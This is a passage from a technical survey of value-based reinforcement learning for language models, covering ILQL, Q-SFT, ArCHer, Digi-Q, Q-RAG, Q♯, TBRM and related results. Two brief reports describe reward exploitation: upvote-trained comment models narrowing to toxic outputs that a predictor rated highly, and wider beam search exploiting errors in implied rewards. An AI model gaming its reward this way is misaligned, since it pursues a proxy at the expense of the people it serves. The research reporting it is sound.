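Two further parts keep the training stable. The $\hat Q$ in the V head's loss comes from a third transformer, the target network, whose parameters move only 0.5% of the way toward the value network's at each update. Without this slow update, every change to the V and Q heads would also shift their training targets. The value network also has two separately trained Q heads, and $\hat Q$ is the lower of their two estimates, which counteracts overestimation.

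The other part is an additional loss that pushes down the Q-values of tokens the records do not contain:

$$L_{\text{extra}}=-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}\right]$$

This is the usual next-token loss, weighted by $\alpha$, with Q-values in place of the model's ordinary scores. It is needed because the behavior model gives even absurd tokens a small probability, and a mistakenly high Q-value could make one of them the top choice.

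### Steering the language model

To generate text, ILQL adjusts the behavior model's log-probability for each token:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)+\beta\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The difference $Q-V$, called the advantage, is positive for tokens whose Q-value is higher than the value of the current text. Here $\beta$ multiplies the values, whereas the KL coefficient of the same name divided them, so a large $\beta$ now makes the values outweigh imitation.

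Suppose that after "The movie" the behavior model gives "was" a probability of 0.9 and "wasn't" a probability of 0.1, and that their advantages are −0.1 and 0.4. With $\beta=4$, the two weights are $0.9\,e^{-0.4}=0.60$ and $0.1\,e^{1.6}=0.50$, which become probabilities of 55% and 45%. With $\beta=8$, the probabilities become 14% and 86%. In most of the experiments the model always chose the most probable token, so here it would switch from "was" to "wasn't" at some $\beta$ between 4 and 8.

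At each position, ILQL's value network computes its estimates from the text so far without simulating any future text, so its look-ahead is purely stored. Training lets ILQL combine parts of mediocre attempts into a better one, which a model that imitates complete attempts cannot do, however carefully those attempts are selected.

### Wordle as a test of the maximum

Snell and colleagues first used Wordle to test whether ILQL could choose well despite a misleading average. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each attempt which letters are correct. The player lost one point for each wrong guess.

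The dataset combined games from three artificial players. A strong player, who always chose the most informative word, supplied 9% of the games. A saboteur, who opened with the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them, supplied 45.5%. A mediocre player, who often guessed at random, supplied the rest. Only about one in six games with the strong opening therefore continued well, so the opening looked bad on average.

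The paper mainly compared ILQL with "single-step" reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of continuing to act as in the recorded data and then picks the best token. The single-step method was ILQL with $\tau=0.5$, so the comparison isolates the effect of shifting the value estimates toward the maximum. ILQL usually gave the higher value to the optimal action, while the single-step method gave it to the action that looked safer. This is direct evidence that the network had learned the intended kind of value, although the researchers designed the dataset to produce a large difference.

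For a more natural test, the researchers collected 214,930 human Wordle games from Twitter. The posts showed only the feedback colors, so the researchers filled in matching words from a list of 200. ILQL did slightly better than the single-step method, averaging 2.13 wrong guesses compared with 2.23. The strong artificial player averaged 1.75. The Wordle networks started from random weights and treated letters as tokens, so these results help evaluate the algorithm but provide little evidence about planning in ordinary language.

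### Dialogue and comments

In the next task, which did involve language, the model asked questions about an image it couldn't see, and a second model that could see the image answered them. The questioner lost one point for each turn until the dialogue identified the image well enough. In a harder version, it also lost two points whenever the answer was exactly "yes" or "no", and a still stricter version extended this penalty to other uninformative answers. The questioner could avoid these penalties only by anticipating how the second model would respond.

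| Method | No penalty | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitating the best records | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitating all records | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

When there was no penalty, the human questions in the dataset were already nearly optimal, and ILQL did no better than imitation. Its advantage grew as the goal differed more from what the people had been doing. Most of the improvement came from learning values at all, since the single-step method achieved much of it. The approximate maximum added a smaller amount.

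The same task shows why the maximum has to be approximate. A version that took the explicit maximum over the whole vocabulary, restrained by the same kind of extra loss, scored −7.32 under the yes/no penalty. Its results also varied about four times as much with the training settings.

Snell and colleagues also trained ILQL on four million Reddit comments. When the reward was a toxicity filter's score, neither ILQL nor the single-step method produced any comment that the filter flagged, while a model trained to imitate only non-toxic comments sometimes did. When the reward was whether people had upvoted a comment, a separate network that predicted upvotes scored ILQL 9.83 out of 10 and the single-step method 6.23. However, the toxicity filter gave every comment from the models trained for upvotes a score of −5, which means moderately toxic. These models had probably settled on a narrow range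 of comments that the upvote predictor rated highly. The experiment shows that ILQL can optimize a noisy reward, but it is weak evidence of planning, because each comment is a single turn and its success may depend mostly on tone.

### Q-SFT: probabilities as Q-values

In later comparisons, plain imitation often beat Q-learning on language tasks. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suggested that part of the problem was the value heads, which start from random weights and so cannot use the pretrained model's knowledge of which tokens are likely. Q-SFT therefore removes the heads and trains the model's own token probabilities, $p$, to act as Q-values.

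For each recorded token, the method computes a target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p(a'\mid s')}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a'\mid s')}$$

after scaling the rewards so that their total never exceeds 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the recorded token's probability toward 1. Q-SFT gives that token only a weight of $y$ and spreads the remaining $1-y$ evenly over the other tokens. If a token appears in half of the records at some point and has a value of 0.8, its probability ends up near 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 recovers the value, which is why the target contains a ratio. Hong, Dragan and Levine prove that, under ideal conditions, $p$ never exceeds the true $Q^*$ for tokens with non-negligible values. The finished system still uses two models, because it reweights the behavior model's probabilities by $e^{\beta p}$.

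Researchers tested Implicit Language Q-Learning on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, the model loses one point for a wrong guess or question. In chess, it earns one point for a win and loses one for an illegal move.

| Task | Recorded games | Imitation | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −4.12 | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
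| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |

In Wordle and Twenty Questions, both value-based methods far outperformed the recorded games they were trained on. In chess, the task that seems to require the most planning, neither matched the average of its training games. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a larger vision-language model trained with Q-SFT averaged a 22% success rate across six types of task, compared with 14% for imitation and 10% for ILQL.

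Some evidence supports the explanation based on pretraining. With only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was larger for bigger pretrained models, and the two methods tied in Wordle, where both began with random weights. But Q-SFT did better than ILQL in chess, where the models also began with random weights, so a more stable loss probably accounts for part of the improvement.

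### Why actions grew from tokens to turns

Q-SFT changed how a network represents values but still treated each token as an action. Other researchers concluded that this was the problem. Treating every token as a step makes the chain of estimates very long, and *GTRL* (2026) also identifies dependence on length as an obstacle in goal-reaching tasks. A conversation with 20 turns of 64 tokens contains 1,280 token decisions but only 20 decisions about what to say. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) found that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of its tasks, while imitating the best attempts took less than a day. The paper also derives worst-case bounds in which the error of a token-level critic is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times that of a turn-level one, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$, this is a factor of 7.6.

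Single tokens are also too small to be meaningful units of reasoning. This is partly why *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models through games, treats complete responses as actions. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes another problem, which arises in tasks with several turns. The state grows by one token at a time within a response, but gains a whole block of outside text between responses. A critic that has to handle both kinds of change tends toward an average that fits neither well.

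Larger actions have a serious drawback, however, because a model can score every token in its vocabulary at once but cannot list every possible sentence to find the best. Snell and colleagues chose tokens for this reason. Their whole-utterance version of ILQL had to write several candidate questions and rank them. It took 22 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 for the token-level version, and scored slightly worse (−5.89 against −5.57). The questions were short, which made the token-level problem easier than it is in longer conversations.

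#### ArCHer

In ArCHer, a critic learns Q-values for whole turns by bootstrapping, while a language model writes each turn token by token. Policy-gradient training uses the critic's advantage for the finished turn as the reward for its tokens. The critic therefore only has to propagate value back across turns, not individual tokens.

This also changes what the Q-values mean. In ArCHer's main version, $V$ is the average Q-value of the replies that the current model would write, with no extra weight on the best ones. The Q-values therefore estimate how well the current policy will do, and the policy improves by moving toward turns with above-average Q-values. Repeating this process can bring the policy close to the behavior that Q-learning seeks directly, without requiring a maximum over sentences.

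With GPT-2 as the language model, ArCHer reached an average score of −17 in Twenty Questions with fewer than 1,000 samples, whereas PPO needed more than 100,000. The claimed hundredfold gain in efficiency comes from this comparison, though −17 is a low score in a game where the worst possible is −20. Zhou and colleagues also tried applying neural Q-learning directly to tokens, but could not get it to learn the tasks.

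A version of ArCHer that learns only from recorded games was also tested with the expectile loss. It scored −14.1 in Twenty Questions, compared with −14.5 for plain averaging and −15.4 for imitating the best recorded games. As in human Wordle, leaning toward the maximum helped only a little.

#### Digi-Q

The reason to learn from old data is clearer in phone control, because every new attempt takes time on a real or simulated device. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to complete tasks on Android phones. The state includes a screenshot, and the action is a command such as a click at given coordinates.

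The pretrained model was poor at judging what a click would do, so it was first trained to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, and then frozen. Bootstrapped Q-learning updated only a small head, about 1% of the parameters, which avoided much of the instability of training a large network on its own estimates. For each recorded screen, a model trained to imitate the original data then generated 16 actions, the Q-function ranked them, and the new policy learned to copy the best one if its advantage was positive. Actions are compared this way only during training, so the finished policy does not compute Q-values when it acts.

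On shopping tasks, Digi-Q succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 47.6% for DigiRL, the best earlier method that used only recorded data. DigiRL reached 57.3% when it could also practice on the device. Another language model judged success on 96 test instructions. When Bai and colleagues trained the Q-function on Monte Carlo values instead of bootstrapped ones, the success rate fell to 37.5%. This drop is much larger than the benefit of the expectile in the language games, and is good evidence that bootstrapping can help when actions are few and meaningful. Without the training on screen changes, the rate was only 31.9%, so the method also depends on a network that represents the consequences of actions.

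### Q-RAG: values for retrieval steps

*Q-RAG* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2025) uses actions of a similar size to search for evidence in a long text. Some questions require several facts from different parts of the text, and it may only be possible to tell that the first fact is useful from what it leads to. The state is the question and the passages found so far, and each action selects another passage. The reward is 1 if the final selection contains all the necessary facts and 0 otherwise.

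One network converts the state into a vector, another converts each passage into a vector, and the Q-value is the inner product of the two. The program can therefore score every available passage, whereas dialogue has too many possible sentences to score them all. Training does not change the language model that writes the final answer, so any planning ability it adds is in the retriever.

Questions in the hardest task of BabiLong, a benchmark that hides facts in very long texts, require at least three facts and attention to the order of events. On this task, Q-RAG's retrieval score, which combines completeness and precision, was 97.8 out of 100 on texts of 1,000 tokens and 96.5 on texts of a million. Supervised training on the same supporting facts reached only about 20. Removing the slowly updated target network reduced the average to 79.2 and made results vary widely between runs, which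 shows that bootstrapping still depends heavily on this safeguard.

Sorokin and colleagues also added look-ahead at run time, using the Q-values to guide a search over sequences of passages. The search did not change average answer accuracy on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The Q-values were apparently sufficient without search for chains this short, though search could still help with longer ones.

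### Token values since ILQL

ILQL's expectile loss has lasted better than its treatment of tokens as actions. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses ILQL, alongside Monte Carlo values, as one of two popular ways to learn from recorded interactions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the expectile loss and the Q and V heads but applies them to whole utterances.

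Several newer systems use token-level values only as critics for policy gradients. *VETTA* (2026) trains one small critic to estimate values for both turns and tokens. *Le Critique* (2026) trains its token values on the final rewards of complete attempts instead of bootstrapping, which introduces bias. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) attributes the weaker record of value functions in language models to the huge number of possible texts and the scarcity of rewards. Its critic reads several other attempts at the same problem and their rewards before evaluating the current one. Training with this critic produced better results than the same policy training without a value function.

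## Q♯ and the star-graph test

Learned values are easiest to test on a problem where the first choice determines success and the remaining steps are routine. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed such a problem, the star graph, in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Next-token training fails on it, and policy gradients did not fix the failure, but Q♯ (pronounced "Q-sharp"), a method that steers a language model with learned values, succeeded. Q♯ estimates optimal Q-values without using Q-learning.

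### How next-token training goes wrong

A star graph consists of a central node and $d$ separate paths leading from it. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the center and a goal, which lies at the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the center to the goal. Each problem uses a new graph, so the model can't rely on memorized routes as it could if the graph stayed the same.

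Suppose the center is node 4, the goal is node 3, and the prompt lists the connections 8–3, 4–9, 2–6, 4–1, 9–2 and 1–8. The two paths from the center are 4, 9, 2, 6 and 4, 1, 8, 3, so the correct first step is to node 1. The connections 4–9 and 4–1 don't show which first step is correct, so the model has to work backward from the goal, from 3 to 8 to 1 to the center. The later steps are far easier because only one connection leads onward from each of nodes 1 and 8.

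In next-token training, the model predicts each of these nodes given the correct earlier ones. It soon learns to look up the connection that leads onward from the latest node, which predicts every node except the first. It has to guess the first node, and with five paths this adds $\ln 5=1.61$ per problem to the training loss, while the other nodes add nothing. To eliminate that loss, the model must learn the whole backward chain, and tracing only part of it doesn't reduce the loss. When the model later writes answers by itself, it picks a first node at random and follows that path without error, usually to the wrong end. Its accuracy with $d$ paths is $1/d$, or 20% with five.

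The failure comes from the training signal. The data are sufficient, since every training answer contains the correct first node. The network is also capable of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that it learns when the answers list the path backward, from the goal to the center, so that each prediction takes only one lookup. In the usual order, the training text reveals the correct nodes along the path, so the network doesn't have to work out the steps that could have taught it to trace a path.

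In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed ArCHer) reproduced the failure with two sizes of GPT-2. They trained each model on 200,000 random graphs. The models solved nearly all of the training graphs, presumably by memorizing the first nodes, but their accuracy on new graphs was only $1/d$.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Q♯ leaves the language model unchanged and steers it with a separate value network. It aims to maximize the reward minus a KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues write the penalty's coefficient as $\eta$ instead of the $\beta$ used in the earlier formula.

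The best policy follows from the earlier equation that ties it to $Q^*$ and $V^*$. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every token, it drops out, which leaves

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\eta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the probabilities are the right-hand sides divided by their total, so they add up to 1. ILQL reweights its behavior model in a similar way, but with values learned without a KL penalty.

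Finding $Q^*$ would normally take bootstrapping, because the value of each token depends on the values of later ones. The state value obeys

$$e^{V^*(s)/\eta}=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\eta}$$

which is the earlier formula for $V^*$ in a different form. In text generation, however, the next state $s'$ is certain, and only the finished answer earns a reward, $R$. So $Q^*(s,a)$ equals $V^*(s')$ for every token before the last, and the equation becomes

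$$e^{V^*(s)/\eta}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{V^*(s')/\eta}\right]$$

The right-hand side is now a plain average over the reference model's next tokens. The same equation holds at $s'$, at the state after it, and so on to the end of the answer. An average of averages is simply an average over complete continuations, so the chain collapses into

$$Q^*(s,a)=\eta\,\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R/\eta}\mid s,a\right]$$

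The optimal Q-value therefore depends only on the rewards the reference model earns when it finishes the text by itself. Zhou and colleagues credit this result to earlier work and contribute a practical way to use it.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens, X and Y, a probability of 50%. It reaches a correct answer 80% of the time after X and 20% of the time after Y. The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The average of $e^{R/\eta}$ is $0.8e^2+0.2=6.11$ for X and $0.2e^2+0.8=2.28$ for Y. Dividing each average by their sum gives the best policy, which picks X about 73% of the time and Y about 27%. The Q-values are 0.91 for X and 0.41 for Y. They are higher than the success rates because the steered model also makes better choices later.

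An older method, controlled decoding, uses the plain success rate in place of $Q^*$. This makes little difference when the penalty is strong and a large one when it is weak:

| $\eta$ | Probability of X with $Q^*$ | Probability of X with success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, the best policy will find a correct ending after either token, so avoiding Y gains it little. It begins with X and Y in the same proportions as the reference model's correct answers. Controlled decoding almost never chooses Y, so it moves further from the reference model than necessary.

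Success rates can also favor the wrong opening. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which one branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while on the other the reference model earns a reward of 1 in 5% of attempts and 0 in the rest. Controlled decoding compares the averages, 0.1 and 0.05, and selects the safe branch. With $\eta=0.1$, the optimal formula gives the risky branch a value of 0.70, so it selects that branch instead. Q-learning made the same choice in the earlier two-token example, but here the choice comes from an average over complete attempts. The exponential gives the few best outcomes most of the weight, which provides the optimism that Q-learning gets from its maximum.

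Collapsing the formula into a single average works only if the next state is certain. If one reader in ten likes an answer, the formula with $\eta=0.1$ gives that answer a value of 0.77 instead of the true 0.1, as though the model could choose its reader. The theorem therefore doesn't cover conversations with people.

### Learning the values without bootstrapping

When the reward is either 1 or 0, the value network only has to estimate the probability that the reference model will finish a given text correctly. The algorithm collects its training data in rounds:

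1. The steered model writes an answer up to a random point.
2. The reference model finishes the answer without steering.
3. Every position after the switch gets the final reward as its label.
4. The network trains as an ordinary classifier on the labels from this round and all earlier ones.

The first step matters because the steered model produces texts that the reference model would rarely write, and a network trained only on the reference model's texts could be unreliable on them. In the mathematics experiments, the first round used only data from the reference model, with 16 answers per question, and a second round added data from the steered model. More rounds brought no major improvement.

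At run time, the network scores the reference model's 20 most probable tokens, and the formula turns the scores into new probabilities. The estimated success rates do not depend on $\eta$, so the same network can steer the reference model weakly or strongly without retraining. Q♯ does not generate and compare possible futures.

The labels are the results of finished answers, so they do not shift as the network learns. Q♯ therefore avoids the instability that ILQL and Q-RAG control with slowly updated target networks. Zhou and colleagues prove that Q♯ approaches the best policy as long as the network can represent the true distribution of rewards. Comparable proofs for bootstrapping methods usually need stronger assumptions. Q♯'s success is evidence that learned values are useful, but it does not support Q-learning's bootstrapped update, which Q♯ never applies.

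The stable labels in Q♯ also have a drawback, because the reference model must sometimes succeed by itself. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, 16 answers will include at least one success 56% of the time. If a solution requires ten decisions in a row and the reference model gets each right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and 16 answers will include a success less than 2% of the time. In the mathematics experiments, Zhou and colleagues discarded every question on which all 16 answers were wrong (or all were right). The second round does not remove this limit, since the label for an opening token still comes from an answer that the reference model completed after that token. The network may generalize from easier problems, but Q♯ has no direct evidence about a long plan that the reference model almost never completes, whereas bootstrapping could in principle assemble the plan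 from parts of different attempts.

### Repairing the shortcut

To see which methods could undo the star-graph shortcut, Zhou and colleagues trained the faulty GPT-2 models further on another 200,000 graphs. They tried several approaches:

| Method | How it learns | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Basic policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one | $1/d$ or lower |
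| DPO | Raises the probability of correct paths relative to wrong ones | 0 on the two larger types of graph |
| RPO | A variant of DPO that prevents its collapse | $1/d$ or lower |
| Controlled decoding | Steers with the success rate | Near perfect |
| Q♯ | Steers with the optimal Q-value | Near perfect |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers in which one is better. Its objective depends only on how the probability of the better answer changes relative to that of the worse one, which explains the collapse. If the probability of the correct path falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while that of the wrong path falls from 0.2 to 0.0002, the objective improves a great deal, but the model rarely writes either path.

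Zhou and colleagues suggest that the policy-based methods failed because transformers have difficulty unlearning the shortcut. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the value network succeeded, since it also has to work out which first node leads to the goal. A plausible reason is that it learns from every position along a path. At the last node, it only has to check whether that node is the goal. One node earlier it needs one lookup, and two nodes earlier it needs two. The easier positions can teach the network parts of the chain of lookups it needs at the first node. Next-token training doesn't teach the chain in this way, because a model can predict the later nodes without considering the goal.

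Controlled decoding also succeeds on the star graph, where the plain average and the optimal Q-value are the same. Once the model has chosen a first node, the rest of the path follows automatically, so both values are 1 for the correct node and 0 for the others. With five paths and $\eta=0.1$, using either one would raise the probability of the correct first node from 20% to 99.98%. The star graph therefore shows the benefit of learning values, but does not test whether optimal values are better than average ones.

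The comparison with REINFORCE is also uneven. Zhou and colleagues trained the value network on correct paths from the dataset and wrong paths the faulty model had generated, whereas REINFORCE had to find correct paths by trial and error. This advantage was probably modest, since random guessing finds the correct path once every two to five attempts. DPO and RPO used the same kind of pairs as the value network and still failed, so access to correct paths cannot fully explain the value network's better result.

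Even with these reservations, the star graph gives unusually clear evidence that values can reflect later consequences. A node that leads to the goal in one graph leads elsewhere in the next, so the network cannot have memorized a value for each node and has to derive it from the connections in the prompt. This suggests that the value network traces paths in some form at run time, although we cannot tell how from accuracy alone. The evidence is also limited to short paths that never branch after the first step.

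### Steering on mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues used a value network with one billion parameters to steer Meta's Llama models on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem. For MATH, they used a sample of 500 test problems.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
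| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

Q♯ was the best method in every case, and its KL divergence from the reference model was roughly a third to a half that of controlled decoding. The formula predicts this smaller divergence. On grade-school problems, however, most of the improvement came from steering with any learned value, and the optimal formula added only 0.6 percentage points. Similarly, much of ILQL's benefit was already present in the version that used plain averages. On MATH, the optimal formula added 2.2 points for Llama 3 and 1.4 for Llama 3.1.

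The small value network could also guide much larger models. With a one-billion-parameter network, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and with a three-billion-parameter network it reached 64.1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved by only about one point. These results support the idea that judging a partial solution can take less capacity than writing one, and they suggest a way to improve a large model with little compute and without retraining it.

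Q♯'s results on math problems are weaker evidence of planning than its star-graph results. In one published example, the model has to work out how many dozen cookies someone should bake to eat two a night for 30 days. The unsteered model correctly calculated 60 cookies but then answered seven dozen, while the steered model divided 60 by 12 and answered five. Steering prevented an error in the last step, which is useful but requires little foresight.

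Simple voting also helped more than steering did. Llama 3 8B scored 85.8% on GSM8K when the most common of eight unsteered answers counted, compared with 78.4% for a single steered answer. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.0% with voting and 46.7% with a single steered answer. Voting requires eight times as many answers. Combining it with steering raised the two scores to 88.1% and 60.1%. Zhou and colleagues did not compare Q♯ with PPO or GRPO on these benchmarks, so the results do not show whether steering can replace the usual training.

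### Is a language model already a Q-function?

Q♯ adds a value network to a language model. *From r to Q* suggests this should be unnecessary, since its subtitle claims that "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". The claim rests on a proof about logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities.

The proof works backward from the model to a reward. Take the logits as Q-values and calculate the value of each state, $V(s)$, from them. Then define the reward for each token as

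$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$$

apart from a term for the reference model. The Bellman equation now holds automatically, so the model is the best possible policy for this reward. The paper also shows that two different rewards can never produce the same optimal Q-values. If two rewards differ, consider the last token at which they do. Everything after it has the same value under both, so the Q-values of that token must differ. The argument relies on the fact that text never returns to an earlier state, and it would fail in a maze where one can walk in circles.

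This result is correct, but it applies to every language model, including a bad one. The faulty star-graph model gives each first node a probability of $1/d$, so it is the optimal policy for a reward that is the same for every path. Its logits are exact Q-values for that reward, but they don't indicate which path leads to the goal. *From r to Q* notes that the implied reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Adding the same number to all the logits at one position changes the Q-values and the reward but not the probabilities, so a model's behavior doesn't determine a unique set of Q-values.

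The claim becomes more substantial after preference training, because DPO fits the implied reward to people's judgments. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their total rewards. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. If this model is right, and training finds the optimal policy for the reward behind the judgments, then the equation that ties the optimal policy to its values applies to the trained model. The change in each token's probability would then measure how far the token's value is above or below the value of the text so far, and DPO would have learned which tokens matter from comparisons of whole answers alone. In practice, the data contain only a few of the possible answers to each prompt, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will generalize correctly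 to the rest.

#### What the summaries show

*From r to Q* tested the idea with a model of 2.8 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. In one post, someone offered $38,000 for an entry-level job asked whether to negotiate. The researchers changed the summary to mention an offer of $250,000 and a management position, and the model's token scores singled out both errors. This shows that training on whole answers can teach a model to identify which words are wrong. But this is one of a few selected examples, and a model can detect such errors by comparing the summary with the post, without considering what will follow.

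The paper also shows that, if the model is optimal, ranking partial texts by their accumulated reward plus the value of the state they reach gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of their log token probabilities. Searching for probable text is therefore equivalent to searching for high-value text, and needs no separate value network. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step (beam search) raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human favorite by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and GPT-4 preferred them less often. *From r to Q* attributes this to over-optimization of the learned reward, meaning that the wider search exploited errors in the implied values.

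#### Recognizing a solution without finding it

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test using Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every node exactly once. Checking such a cycle is easy, but finding one is hard. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs that each contained a correct cycle and an incorrect one. They then scored new answers by how much training had changed the model's probability of producing them, as DPO does. These scores identified the correct cycle in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the trained model never generated a correct cycle itself, even for the graphs it had trained on.

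A model can score finished plans almost perfectly and still have no useful way to choose its first step. To separate correct answers from wrong ones by a margin of $\delta$, it need not raise the total probability of the correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\delta=\beta$. If the original model wrote a correct cycle once in a billion attempts, the trained model could recognize every cycle and still write one only about three times in a billion. The star graph was different because the value network had to score an unfinished path.

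Razin and colleagues also found that rewards implied by a language model depend more on exact wording than those of a separate reward model. Raising the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In tests with six language models, the implied rewards were less accurate after the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Sensitivity to wording is a serious weakness for planning, since a good plan remains good when reworded.

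The identity between logits and Q-values is best understood as a claim about form. A language model can output a Q-value for every token, and its current logits are the Q-values of some reward. Whether they predict success at a given task depends on how the model was trained.

### Training the logits as Q-values

If the logits can hold useful Q-values, one can try to train them for this purpose. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, do so with a loss based on the Bellman equation. The Bellman residual is the amount by which the two sides of that equation differ at one token. The method, abbreviated TBRM, adds up the residuals over a whole answer and squares the total. Most of the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

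$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_\theta(s_1)-\frac{R}{\beta}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $V_\theta(s_1)$ is the value of the prompt, calculated from the model's logits; $R$ is the reward for the finished answer; and the sum measures how much more probable the answer is under the model than under the reference model. Values are in units of $\beta$.

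For example, suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy gives the right answer a probability of 88%, and the value of the prompt is 1.43. The three terms are 1.43, −2 and 0.57 for the right answer, and 1.43, 0 and −1.43 for the wrong one. Both sets of terms add up to 0, so the loss is 0. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 50% instead, the last term would be 0 for both answers, and no value of the prompt could make both totals 0.

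TBRM needs no critic or rewards for individual steps, and it can train on a single answer per question. It can also learn from answers that a different policy generated. Yuan and colleagues prove that errors in this setting do not grow exponentially with the length of the answer, provided the data cover the states that the trained model will visit.

TBRM is closer to Q-learning than Q♯ is, because it starts from the Bellman equation and treats the model's own outputs as Q-values. But it does not move each estimate toward the estimate at the next state, as Q-learning characteristically does. The intermediate values cancel, and the final reward sets the target for the whole answer. Errors at individual tokens can also cancel, so a low loss on a few answers does not guarantee that each token has the right value. Training makes an answer more likely when its reward is higher than expected given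 the prompt's value and the penalty, much as a policy gradient with a baseline does.

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, including two years of the AIME competition. The average scores were as follows:

| Method | Answers per problem in training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 |
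| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

With the same number of answers per problem, TBRM led by about one point on average, though not on every benchmark. For example, PPO was ahead on AIME 2024 with the larger model, and GRPO was ahead on OlympiadBench with the smaller one. With one answer per problem, TBRM took 22.5% less time to train than PPO and used a third less memory, because TBRM has no critic to train.

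These results show that value-based training can compete with policy gradients on current reasoning tasks, but not that it produces better planning. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they don't test whether the logits in the middle of a solution predict its success. The trained models checked their work and backtracked, but so do models trained with policy gradients.

A later study tried the loss on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Plain TBRM was unstable, and its loss fluctuated without a clear downward trend. Training became steadier when the method compared each answer's residual with the average for other answers to the same puzzle, and the highest accuracy during training rose from 61% to 73%.

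A model trained only to imitate worked examples solved 33% of the puzzles on its first attempt and 76% within 16 attempts. Plain TBRM raised the first figure to 55% but left the second about the same, at 74%. The model had apparently learned to choose solutions it could already produce rather than to solve new puzzles. The steadier version eventually solved 84% within 16 attempts, which suggests that it did find new solutions, although its first-attempt success fell to 46%.

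## Q-learning against policy gradients on path-finding problems

The mathematics benchmarks could not show what TBRM and the policy-gradient methods had each learned. On a small graph, researchers can check the model's score for every possible step. Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of Q-learning and policy gradients on path-finding in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2026, first released in September 2025). They credit Q-learning with preserving a variety of solutions and being able to learn from another policy's attempts. However, the successful Q-learner received a reward at every step, while the policy-gradient learner received one reward for the whole path.

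### The task and the model

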